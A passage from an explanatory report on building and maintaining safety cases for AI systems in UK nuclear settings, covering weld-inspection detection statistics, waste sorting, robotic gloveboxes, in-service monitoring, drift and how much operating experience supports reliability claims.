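    - The system finds at least 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence. Evidence: a blind trial.
    - Radiographers deal correctly with the films they receive. Evidence: trials with radiographers.
  - Claim 3: the system meets the requirements in the future.
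    - The software changes only when the dutyholder approves a change. Evidence: version records.
    - A fall in performance would come to light. Evidence: a plan for checking cleared films and counting false alarms.

A better AI model would strengthen only one or two of these branches. Most of the others depend on knowledge of welds, films and people.

### What the weld system would do

A radiographer currently examines the films for pores, elongated gas holes called wormholes, and places where the metal has not fused. Under the proposal, one AI component would separate films with defects from clear ones, and a second would decide whether each defect is actionable or acceptable. ONR puts the benefit at roughly £20 million for a typical new power station.

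ONR's report describes the radiographer's remaining job in two ways. In one passage, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared ones. In another, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. The first is more cautious because a person confirms each rejection, but under both, nobody looks at most of the cleared films.

That makes the AI responsible for them under European inspection practice, as set out in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). Non-destructive testing means examining a component without damaging it. ENIQ distinguishes AI that double-checks a person's analysis, AI that alerts a person who still reads everything, AI that decides which areas a person reads, and AI that works alone. It concludes that all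 four need qualification, the formal process of showing that an inspection method works, because even a supposedly independent double-check could influence the person. The guidance is still current, since ENIQ (2026) added it to the list of recommended practices in its main methodology.

### How many defects the test needs

The target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at 95% confidence, which ONR calls the current industry standard. The 95% confidence means that a detector that falls short of 90% should have at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test.

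Suppose that a detector finds each defect with probability 0.9. It will find all of *n* defects with probability 0.9ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The test is long enough once that probability is no more than 0.05:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

The detector therefore has to find 29 defects out of 29. If the test allows one miss, it has to find 45 out of 46, because a 90% detector would do at least that well with probability 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.048.

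Higher targets need far larger tests.

| Detection rate to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Defects needed, with no misses |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The standard is 90% partly because a higher figure would have required many more test samples. An aircraft-design handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program that predicts crack growth, calls the choice rather arbitrary, since nobody particularly wanted to know which cracks inspectors would find 90% of the time.

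The test is also hard to pass. A detector that really finds 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, so developers will be tempted to try again. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an article from the standards body ASTM, describes a test for aerospace inspectors that allows a second attempt. An inspector who misses one of the first 29 defects may get 17 more, and passes by finding them all, for a total of 45 out of 46. Because of the second chance, someone who finds exactly 90% of defects would pass about 7% of the time, slightly more than the nominal 5%. The problem could be worse with AI, because developers can produce new versions cheaply. If they tried five detectors that each find 90% of defects, testing each on fresh films, the chance that at least one would find 29 out of 29 is about 21%.

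The calculation also assumes that all the defects are of the same type and size. A detector might find 99% of pores but only half of the places where metal has not fused. On a test with 27 pores and two fusion defects, it would get a perfect score about one time in five. To make the 90% claim separately for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, a dutyholder would need at least 87 defects, and more if detection varied with the thickness of the metal.

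Defect size also matters because larger defects are usually easier to find. "90% of actionable defects" could mean 90% of the smallest ones that matter, or 90% on average with a lower rate for the smallest. The first is a much stricter requirement. Claim 1 should state which is meant, and developers need to settle this before anyone chooses the test films.

### Choosing the test films

For a conventional inspection, engineers can use physics to predict which defects will be hardest to see, test those, and argue that the rest are easier. ENIQ expects this to work less well for machine learning, so the justification has to rely more on experiments. The test should still include the physically difficult defects, but it should also include types that were rare in the training data, even if a person would spot them at once.

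ENIQ also recommends one blind trial, in which the developers know nothing about the films in advance. They must freeze the software before the trial. Conventional qualification usually involves an open trial of the procedure followed by a blind trial of the operator, but the distinction matters less when software does most of the operator's work.

Finding enough films with defects may be difficult. ONR notes that high-quality manufacturing produces few defects, so developers may need films from other applications or synthetic images. Either could help with training, but a test on 29 synthetic defects would demonstrate 90% detection only for synthetic defects.

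The two AI components also have to be tested together. If the first detects 95% of actionable defects and the second correctly classifies 95% of those, the system finds about 90%. If each manages only 90%, the system finds 81% and misses its target.

### What happens to the missed defects

To illustrate the target with invented numbers, suppose a project has 10,000 welds, each with one film, and 100 of the welds have actionable defects. At 90% detection, the AI flags 90 of the defective welds and misses 10. If it raises no false alarms, it clears 9,910 films, including those of the 10 defective welds it missed.

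A radiographer now checks a random 5% of the cleared films, about 496. On average, these contain 0.5 of the 10 missed defects, and the other 9.5 remain in the plant. Sampling therefore measures the miss rate but does not correct it. To find half of the missed defects, the radiographer would have to read half of the cleared films, which would remove much of the reason for using AI.

Even as a measurement, the sample is weak. It has about a 60% chance of containing no missed defects, and that chance would still be about one in twenty if the AI had missed 58 of the 100 defects. One clean sample therefore could not distinguish a good detector from one that finds fewer than half of the defects. The radiographer might also overlook a rare defect after reading hundreds of clean films.

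Mixing films with known defects into the AI's normal workload would measure detection better, though it wouldn't recover the missed defects either. A set of 29 such films would give as much statistical information about the detection rate as the original test.

Whether 10 missed defects are acceptable depends partly on how well people do. In the 2023 sandbox, the group discussing structural inspection estimated that human inspectors, supported by modelling, detect around 90% of defects. If radiographers do equally well on these welds, replacing them with the AI would leave the number of missed defects unchanged. If a radiographer and the AI both read every film and made independent mistakes, they would together miss only one defect in 100. Their mistakes probably would not be fully independent, since a faint defect is hard for both to detect, but by using the AI alone the companies would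 still be giving up some safety in return for speed.

ENIQ points out that human inspectors vary, while a frozen model is consistent. This makes the model easier to test, but if it misses a defect on a film, it will miss it every time it processes that film. When a radiographer misses a defect, a second radiographer, or the same one on another day, might catch it.

The rest of the safety argument has to come from other safeguards. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that an aircraft inspection that finds nine out of ten flaws reduces the probability of failure by only a factor of ten. For a weld, good workmanship keeps the number of defects low, and pressure tests or leak detection could reveal some of those that remain. ONR expects several independent layers of this kind, so that no single failure leads to harm.

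The 2023 group went further, according to ONR and the Environment Agency. Like the three nuclear regulators in 2024, it saw no way to put a reliability number on an AI component, and it also worried that such numbers would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where failure could have significant consequences, it advised assuming that the AI component fails every time. In the illustration, applying this strictly means the other layers must cope with all 100 defective welds, not 10. The group preferred to test whether the whole system meets its functional requirements. The 90% target fits that approach if it is a requirement for the inspection as a whole, like the one human inspectors have to meet, but it does not justify using 0.1 as a factor in a calculation of the plant's risk.

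### False alarms

The weld proposal has a more basic gap. ONR reports that the developers trained and tested the models on images of each type of defect, with no normal images in either set. This may be reasonable for the second component, which only has to grade defects that the first has found. But the first component has to tell defective films from normal ones, and nearly all the films it checks would be normal.

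A test without normal films cannot show how often the system raises false alarms. A program that labelled every film "defective" would find all 29 defects, but it would also send all 10,000 films to the radiographer and save nothing. Films with a defect also show some sound metal around it, so the network has probably learned something about normal welds, but it has not been tested on whole films without defects. ENIQ requires data with representative examples of both flaws and non-flaws.

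False alarms are less serious than missed defects, as ASTM (2021) accepts in its guide to software that helps inspectors recognise defects, but they still affect the safety argument. In the illustration, a false alarm rate of 10% would add 990 films to the 90 with real defects, so 11 out of 12 flagged films would show a sound weld. A radiographer might start to dismiss the flags. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more defects. The requirements therefore need a figure for each type of error, measured at the same sensitivity setting.

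### Waste sorting and the gamma check

In Britain, intermediate-level radioactive waste costs more to store and dispose of than low-level waste. When the two are mixed, operators treat everything as intermediate-level as a precaution, according to The Engineer's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to invest £9.5m in autonomous radioactive waste sorting project*. Sorting by hand is slow and hazardous. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes workers at the Oldbury site who handle some of the waste in full protective clothing, using gripping tools that reach over thick walls.

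In the sandbox proposal, AI identifies particular items by sight, which operators do now, and it currently detects about 80% of them. A conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. The manual process, which also includes gamma checks, has had no "misconsignment" errors (waste sent to the wrong category), and the companies want to keep that record while working faster.

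The gamma check is independent of the camera and the network, but it may not make up for the AI's 80%. If it examines only the items that the AI has picked out, it can catch wrong picks but not missed items. How much that matters depends on which kind of waste the AI is meant to pick out, which is unclear from ONR's description.

| Error | AI picks out intermediate-level items | AI picks out low-level items |
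| --- | --- | --- |
| AI misses an item | Intermediate-level waste stays with the low-level waste, and the gamma check never sees it | Low-level waste stays in the higher category, which wastes money |
| AI picks the wrong item | The gamma check can return a low-level item, which avoids unnecessary cost | The gamma check can stop an intermediate-level item from joining the low-level waste |

Suppose a batch contains 100 intermediate-level items that the AI has to remove. At 80% detection, it leaves 20 behind. The gamma check confirms the 80 it picked, and the other 20 go out with the low-level waste. A better gamma detector would not help, because those 20 never reach it. The dutyholder would have to measure the remaining waste as well.

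If the AI picks out low-level items instead, everything else stays in the higher category by default. A missed item then wastes storage space, while the dangerous error is a wrong pick, which the gamma check can catch. This arrangement can support a much stronger safety claim with the same camera, network and detector, even at 80%.

The record of no errors should also include the number of items sorted. By the zero-failure formula, 29 correctly sorted items would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%, while 2,995 would support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. To show that the AI system is as good as the manual one, the companies would need to know how many items people have sorted and how a mistake would have been discovered.

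### Reading the sludge

In the other waste proposal, a camera films drops of sludge. The AI traces how each drop changes shape, and conventional algorithms use this to estimate how runny the sludge is. An operator then decides how far to fill a storage container. The provisional target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. Sellafield has published a possible saving of £100 million to £500 million.

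The target is undemanding, but the AI only advises and a qualified person decides. A safety case would still need to define "correctly", since a slight error matters less than mistaking a runny sludge for a stiff one. The developers do not have a training set yet and will probably make one by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig. They will then have to show that sludge filmed in a real plant behaves like the test materials.

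### The robotic glovebox

One of the two applications in the 2023 sandbox was a glovebox in which robot arms handle radioactive material. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) describe an attempt to build a safety case for such a system with SACE, the University of York's method for whole systems. They started with a real test glovebox with two robot arms and imagined adding AI that would find a radioactive sample, then cut, clean and package it.

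Two of the hazards that the team found, with the resulting requirements, were:

- The arm is carrying an object, its own mounting frame is in the way, and it keeps going. The collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox. Requirement: the arm keeps a safe separation from the frame while moving.
- The arm is gripping a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, and it continues. This could damage the object or spread contamination inside the glovebox. Requirement: the arm has the correct tool attached before it grips anything.

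Neither requirement can be tested yet. "Safe separation" needs a specified distance, which would depend on the arm's speed and how accurately the cameras locate it. But each requirement traces back to a specific hazard. The second may not need AI, since a simple sensor could identify the tool. Mulvana and colleagues found many such cases, where pre-programmed automation could replace an autonomous decision. They also warn that AI can make an otherwise sound system less safe.

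The work required much more effort than the team had available. The full set of tasks produced so many scenarios that they cut the analysis to four: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. Changing one part of the description often meant redoing the others. The project was about 40% complete when they reported on it, and they estimated that a first safety case for AI roughly doubles the time spent on safety assurance.

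They had two more fundamental difficulties. SACE asks engineers to validate each stage but does not tell them how, so the team relied on peer review to judge whether it had considered all the relevant conditions. The order of work was also a problem. Mulvana and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot apply SACE after they have chosen the hardware, because the hazards should shape the design. Yet they also observe that very few nuclear systems start from a blank slate, and theirs did not. This could be a serious obstacle for companies that want to add AI to existing equipment. (Richard Hawkins, who helped create SACE, is one of the paper's authors, which makes the criticisms more convincing.)

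The sandbox group found a simpler way to deal with the collision hazard. ONR and the Environment Agency report that the key change would be replacing the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault. A collision might still ruin a sample, but the claim that no radioactive material escapes would no longer depend on the AI.

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) reaches a similar design for a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond for nuclear waste. Whiskers around the robot press switches when they touch something, and the switches cut power to the propellers. The device is crude, since a more sophisticated robot could steer around the obstacle, but it is simple enough to support a strong claim. The robot also has to avoid most obstacles without relying on the switches. Otherwise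 they would wear out, or the operators would tire of the interruptions and disable them.

Anderson and Dennis also outline a robot that could take evasive action using a conventional collision sensor and a program of explicit rules, which engineers could check mathematically. They expected this to become feasible in the medium term, once suitable programming languages and tools were available. Even then, the safety claim would rest on the sensor and the rules, not on the machine-learning component that recognises objects.

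## How is the case kept current once the system is in use?

A safety case covers a particular version of a system working in particular conditions, and both can change once the system is in use. Cameras age, suppliers release new software, and managers find new jobs for equipment that has worked well. ONR considers monitoring in service even more important for AI than for other components, because AI depends so strongly on data. Keeping the case current is a cycle of six steps:

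1. Record the assumptions behind each claim.
2. Attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that show when a claim may be false, and give each one a threshold.
3. Collect operating data, reports of incidents, and the occasions when operators overrule the AI.
4. Compare the results with the claims.
5. Decide whether to continue, restrict or stop using the system.
6. Revise the case and record which version of the system it covers.

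### One claim through the cycle

Take the claim that the weld inspection system finds at least 90% of actionable defects. The numbers and events here are invented.

The claim is based on a blind trial, so it assumes that normal work resembles the trial. The software must be the same version, and the metals, weld shapes, imaging equipment and mix of defects must be similar. Someone must be responsible for each assumption. An engineer who buys a new film scanner, for example, needs to know that a safety claim depends on the old one.

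As an indicator, staff mix 50 films with known defects into the AI's workload every quarter. They investigate if it misses six or more. The chance of reaching that threshold depends on how good the AI really is:

| Share of defects the AI really finds | Chance of six or more misses in a quarter |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 4% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 85% | 78% |
| 80% | 95% |

A lower threshold would reveal a decline sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with this threshold, an AI system that keeps finding 95% of defects has about a one in seven chance of a false alarm in any year. The films also have to be new each time, because a frozen model would give the same results on the old ones.

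Staff also record image quality, the share of films the AI flags, and any defects that pressure tests reveal later. Radiographers' decisions to overrule the AI help reveal false alarms, but not defects the AI missed in films that no radiographer looks at. Vague worries belong in the records too. Adelard distinguishes noticing that "something may be wrong" from establishing that there is an error, and wants operators to speak up even if an investigation then finds nothing.

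In the third quarter, the AI misses nine of the 50 defects. A system that found 95% of defects would miss at least nine of 50 less than once in a thousand quarters. Eight of the nine films were scanned on a replacement scanner that the site had installed six weeks earlier, and its images have less contrast than those in the trial.

The dutyholder restricts the AI to films from the other scanners, and radiographers read every film from the new one. They also reread the films from the new scanner that the AI has already cleared, because the defects it missed may be in the plant. If the misses had come from every scanner, with no obvious cause, the dutyholder would have had to stop using the AI altogether.

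The team adjusts the scanner until its images match those in the trial, rather than retraining the model on the new images, because leaving the model unchanged means less retesting. The AI then finds 29 out of 29 known defects on fresh films from the adjusted scanner, and the dutyholder lifts the restriction. The revised safety case lists the scanner settings as an assumption and adds a contrast check before the AI reads any film. The version record identifies which model, scanner settings and edition of the safety case go together.

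### Choosing indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. Developers must record which version of the product the data came from, and reconsider the indicators when they update the software.

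The standard requires developers to use leading indicators, which give warning before events such as crashes, and not just lagging indicators, which count those events afterwards. One leading indicator is how often a vehicle unexpectedly switches to its fail-safe mode.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The safety target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. An airport with 1,000 operations a day would take nearly three years to reach a million, so a count of departures alone would give very little warning. Denney and Pai also attach indicators to individual safeguards, such as how often the system fails to disconnect the neural network when it should. For each indicator, they specify a threshold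 and an exposure, which is the number of operations or hours over which to count.

They adjust the exposure for particular conditions. If a tenth of taxi operations take place at dusk on a wet runway, the limit there becomes one departure per 100,000. (That would use up the whole allowance in one set of conditions, so a real limit would have to be stricter.)

When readings come from samples, it makes more sense to treat a breached threshold as a reason to investigate, with restrictions in place until the investigation ends, than as proof that the claim is false. In the weld example, a detector that finds 95% of defects would breach the threshold by chance about once in 26 quarters. Ratiu and colleagues do treat a breach as proof that the claim is false, though they don't treat a satisfactory reading as proof that it is true. For a fleet of vehicles, they suggest responses that range from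 lowering the speed, through reducing the permitted area, to grounding the fleet.

They also raise objections to their own approach. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late for anyone to act on it. As a partial answer, they propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If an indicator for a high-level claim fails while all those below it look normal, the set of indicators has a gap. This happened in the invented scanner example, where detection fell although no measure of image quality had given a warning.

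### What reopens the case

Different events affect different parts of the safety case.

| Trigger | Parts that reopen |
| --- | --- |
| Planned model update | Training and test evidence, and the data if they have changed; hazard analysis if tests reveal new kinds of error; operator trials if the output looks different |
| Changed surrounding equipment | Operating domain; relevance of the data; tests on the real hardware; independence of the AI and its guard |
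| Drift | Operating domain; data; test evidence; choice of indicators |
| New use | Nearly everything, starting with the AI's role and the hazard analysis |
| New supplier version | The same parts as for a planned update, plus security; the dutyholder may have to rely mainly on its own tests |
| Incident | The claim that failed; the hazard analysis; other claims that rely on the same evidence; indicators that gave no warning |

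The effect of a new use is easy to underestimate because the software may be identical. ONR and the Canadian and American regulators give two examples in their joint paper (ONR, 2024). A company might install a model that detects fires in an auxiliary building in a room that contains safety equipment. Even if the model performed equally well there, a missed fire would matter more. A company might also use a model that inspects welds in one metal on another metal, where the images could look quite different. In its 2026 report, ONR accepts that lessons from one application can speed up the next, but less so when the new use leaves more of the decision to the AI.

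A dutyholder that buys in a model may not control when it changes. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of large language models may update them without notice, so a customer cannot assume that the version it tested is still in use. In their case study, a government pilot used GPT-4o in place of one of the two people who score each tender. Inconsistency between the AI and the remaining person averaged 2.8%, against 3.0% between two people. The government would have to repeat that comparison if the supplier changed the model.

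ONR adds that suppliers may be reluctant to share evidence they regard as intellectual property, while the dutyholder remains legally accountable. It advises settling these matters early. A contract could specify a fixed version, require notice of changes, and let the dutyholder keep using the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier can withdraw the old version, the dutyholder also needs another way to do the job.

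Companies that develop general-purpose models have a similar problem. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities at intervals. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test also lack the capability. This saves work, but whether the assumption holds depends on how fast models improve between tests. The reviewers want a safety case to justify how long it remains valid.

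### Why a small retraining reopens so much

Retraining has side effects because a neural network uses many of the same weights for everything it has learned. Suppose the weld system misses too many wormholes, and its developers add 200 films of wormholes to the training data. Training adjusts the weights until the answers on wormholes improve, but some of those weights also help the network recognise pores, so its answers on pores may change too.

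Adelard advises dutyholders to expect every retraining to remove some errors and introduce others. Even the order of the training data can make a significant difference to the resulting model. The new errors may not show in an average score. For example, if the old version misses five of 100 test defects and the new one misses four, three of those four may be defects that the old version found. Radiographers who have learned the old version's weaknesses would then be looking for the wrong things.

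Lee and colleagues offer an argument template for systems that change repeatedly, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. It has four supports:

- a controlled process for making the update and for going back to the old version;
- a comparison that finds no statistically significant decline in safety;
- indicators that stay within limits declared beforehand;
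- a record of who approved the revised case.

The comparison is the weak point, because a small test can easily fail to detect a real decline. Suppose the old version misses five of 100 defects, and the new version misses the same five plus four others, nearly twice as many. If both versions were equally good, the probability that all four differences would favour the old one is (½)⁴, or about 6%. That is just above the usual 5% significance threshold, so the new version would pass.

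A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable decline in advance and accept the new version only if the tests rule out a larger one. Lee and colleagues use this kind of rule in a different template, for comparing AI with an existing system. The dutyholder should also compare each version with the one it originally approved, because declines that look minor individually can add up. Five updates that each lose one percentage point would take a detector from 95% to 90%.

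#### Continuous learning

Some AI systems keep learning from the data they receive in service. This could help them adapt to slow changes in their surroundings, but the model in use soon differs from the one that was tested. Adelard says that to justify such a system, a dutyholder would have to show that every way its behaviour might change is safe, which is infeasible in most cases. Adelard would restrict continuous learning to applications that can tolerate anything the AI might do.

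Dutyholders can still learn from operating data without letting the model change by itself. They can collect the data, retrain a copy offline, and test it before release. (Some regulators may also authorise specified changes in advance.)

### Limiting the work

ONR states that not every change needs complete revalidation. If every change required repeating all the original tests, dutyholders might put off useful repairs. ONR recommends an impact assessment to determine whether a change affects the system's inputs, its data quality, the model's behaviour, or the safety functions that depend on its output.

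Adelard appears stricter, since it expects almost any change to the training process to require complete revalidation of the model. The two positions are compatible, because many changes do not involve training, and revalidating the model is not the same as redoing the whole safety case. For the weld system, an impact assessment might reach these conclusions:

- A new computer should not change the model's answers. Engineers run a large archive of old films through it and compare the answers with the originals. If they match, most of the evidence still applies.
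- A new scanner changes the inputs. Engineers have to show that its images fall within the range covered by the trial, or test the AI on them.
- Retraining changes the model. Developers repeat all the tests of the AI, but the structural analysis that defines an actionable defect is unaffected.
- A heavier workload for radiographers leaves the model alone, but earlier trials of how well they respond to its flags may no longer apply.

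An assessment has to cover changes that look routine. The CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's losses both began with ordinary software updates, and the Nimrod's fire hazard came partly from later modifications.

For conventional software, tools can help trace the effects of a change. Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues (2019) developed a method for identifying the parts of a safety case that a change affects, described in *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases*. Tracing is less useful inside a neural network. An engineer can trace a claim about pores to the model, but not to a separate set of weights for pores, so a change to the model reopens all the claims about it.

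This makes upkeep expensive, and Adelard wants dutyholders to consider the cost while designing the system. Adelard suggests that AI may be practical only where they expect very few updates to the system or changes in its surroundings.

### Drift and unfamiliar inputs

Drift is harder to manage than a planned change because nobody decides to make it. The joint paper by ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts distinguishes data drift, where the original data no longer represent what the system encounters in operation, from model drift, where the model no longer represents what it is supposed to describe.

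Let *x* be a film and *y* the correct answer for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a "covariate shift" as a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs, while P(*y*|*x*), the correct answer for a given input, stays the same. A scanner that gradually produces darker images causes this kind of shift. If a new structural analysis shows that smaller pores are dangerous, P(*y*|*x*) changes instead. The films look the same as before, but the correct answer for some of them has changed from "acceptable" to "actionable". No check on the images could detect this change, so the engineers who revise the analysis have to tell the people who look after the AI.

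Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that differ from the training data. One common method trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. Other methods measure how far an input is from the training examples.

These methods examine one input at a time, so they can miss slow drift. Hundreds of films might each look normal even though the batch as a whole has become darker. To find such drift, engineers can compare each batch with the original data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

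An alert can lead to a request for human help, a switch to a safer fallback, or eventually retraining. Hodge and colleagues note that developers may then also have to retrain the detector and update the safety case.

The detectors have several weaknesses:

- An input can look familiar and mean something new. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors still struggle with inputs that closely resemble the training data.
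- A difference may not matter. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may raise an alarm under a black one, though the colour has no effect on whether it hits anything. Too many such alarms also slow the system down.
- The model can be wrong about familiar inputs. If training failed to teach it a particular traffic sign, a detector that looks only for unusual images has no reason to object.
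- The detector usually learns from the same data as the model, so it can share the model's blind spots.

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They add that even a system that is right 99% of the time can be dangerous in the other 1%. Adelard concluded in March 2026 that dutyholders should not rely heavily on these detectors, and that developers should make the AI itself more robust. A detector is still useful as a leading indicator, provided it is not the only protection.

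### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed in 2015 to make monitoring part of the safety case. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* uses an aviation example to describe a case that engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life, so that they can manage safety before an accident forces them to. The approach links monitoring results to changes in the argument. If a reading crosses its threshold, engineers can see which claim is in doubt and which other claims depend on it.

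Later researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence remains. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this with safety performance indicators. It also describes an earlier approach that starts with an estimated probability of failure and revises it as operating results arrive. But *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) lists continuing confidence in the safety measures as an unsolved challenge.

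Automatic updates can make the calculated confidence too high. If a program counted every cleared weld without a reported defect as a success, the figure would rise each month even though nobody had looked at most of the films. The calculation should include only results that somebody has checked.

Denney and Pai want their own version to reveal "practical drift", the gradual loss of safety margins as people adapt a system to everyday pressures. An airport might let the taxiing aircraft stray further from the centreline in good weather to keep traffic moving. If nothing goes wrong, the wider limit becomes normal, and then somebody relaxes another safeguard. At the weld site, one manager might make the AI less sensitive to reduce false alarms, while another halves the sample of cleared films. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but the smaller sample makes it harder to notice the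 defects that the less sensitive AI misses.

Denney and Pai do not rule out relaxing a safeguard. If operating data show that the dutyholder can safely relax one, the dutyholder should change the safety case as well as the practice.

### What monitoring misses

An indicator can measure only what somebody thought to measure. If the only defects in the test films are pores, wormholes and unfused metal, the results don't show how well the AI finds cracks. A missed crack might stay hidden until the weld leaked years later. Retraining could make this worse if developers used films from service and accepted the AI's own "clear" as the correct label, because the next version would be trained to treat welds with missed defects as sound.

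People's behaviour also changes with experience. The three regulators observe that reactor operators learn to trust their instruments because the instruments are reliable and their faults are usually easy to spot. Operators who trusted an AI system in the same way might stop checking it, and so no longer be an effective backup. Adelard adds that this trust can persist after the system's performance declines. If drift makes the AI less accurate, operators may still judge it by what they saw in its first year.

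The dutyholder can't easily tell from records of overruled decisions whether radiographers have stopped questioning the AI. A fall from 40 a month to five could also mean that the AI has improved. To find out, the dutyholder could occasionally show radiographers a wrong answer and see whether they correct it, with a safeguard to keep the planted error out of the real inspection results.

Loss of skill is a related risk, and ONR is particularly concerned about it where a person makes the final decision or has to take over for safety reasons when the AI is unavailable. The weld example depends on people for both. When the scanner caused trouble, the dutyholder had radiographers read all its films. After five years of looking mainly at films the AI had flagged, they might be slower and less accurate at finding faint defects, and the company might employ fewer of them. The regulators and Adelard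 support this point with argument but no measurements, so it is hard to say how quickly the skill would fade.

The regulators suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for people whose jobs AI supports. For radiographers, regular practice would probably matter as much as a certificate. They could read a share of all films without seeing the AI's answers. That would maintain their skill, independently check the cleared films, and produce more trustworthy labels for future training, though it would take some of the time the AI was meant to save.

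## How much operating experience justifies a stronger claim?

A dutyholder whose AI system has worked for years without a failure will want to use that record, perhaps to claim a higher integrity level or to reduce supervision. The required length of the record depends mainly on how rare failures must be. The formula that gave 29 defects for the weld trial also gives the number of failure-free demands needed for each safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that works continuously, engineers can divide 3 by the permitted number of failures per hour to get the failure-free hours needed. The figures below are for 95% confidence, and the years are for one system running day and night.

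| Integrity level | Permitted failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands | Permitted failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | below 0.1 | 29 | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | below 0.01 | 299 | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | below 0.001 | 2,995 | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | below 0.0001 | 29,956 | below 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

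Aviation has an even stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take about three billion flight hours, or 1,000 years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

The demand figures look more manageable, but real demands can be rare. A shutdown system that has to act once a year would need 299 years of service to support a SIL 2 claim, so engineers simulate the demands instead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that ONR counts such statistical testing towards "independent confidence building". ONR has usually applied this approach to systems that are one of several layers of protection, so that no single system needs an extreme target.

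An operating record with one failure can still support a claim. Showing a failure probability below 0.001 takes about 4,740 demands with one failure, compared with 2,995 with none, provided the dutyholder decided in advance to allow one. In practice, engineers will usually want to correct the fault, and the corrected system will not yet have an operating record.

### What the figures assume

The table assumes that demands are independent, that they resemble future use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI.

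Successive inputs to an AI system are often nearly the same. Suppose a network sorts 299 waste items correctly, but they arrived in groups of about ten, each group filmed in the same light. If the network tends to get a whole group right or wrong, the 299 items count as only about 30 independent demands, which is enough for SIL 1 but not SIL 2. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a long run without failures can even reduce confidence, unless the software might be free of faults. One possible reason is that the run may show only that the tests were alike.

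The conditions in which a system has operated matter as much as the number of demands it has handled. For example, a network might fail once in 10,000 demands in clear air and once in 20 in dust. If 1% of demands occur in dust, its overall failure probability is about 0.0006, which is within the SIL 3 band. If dust rises to 20% of demands, the probability is just over 0.01, which is within the SIL 1 band, even though the network has not changed. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, therefore uses a separate failure probability for each situation. This represents the risk more accurately but requires more data, since 299 failure-free demands in clear air provide no direct evidence about dust.

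Updates limit how much operating experience each version of a model can build up. A model that receives 40 demands a day and is updated every three months handles about 3,600 demands per version. That could be enough for SIL 3, but SIL 4 would take more than two years without an update.

Unnoticed failures make an operating record look better than it is. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes plausible but wrong AI outputs that may go unnoticed until they affect other equipment. If staff notice only one failure in ten, 299 demands without a known failure support a failure probability below about 0.1, not the 0.01 they would support if staff noticed every failure.

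Even when a failure is noticed, the log may record too little about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a vehicle's planned action is safe. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessors try to use them cautiously.

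### Are "hundreds of successful operations" enough?

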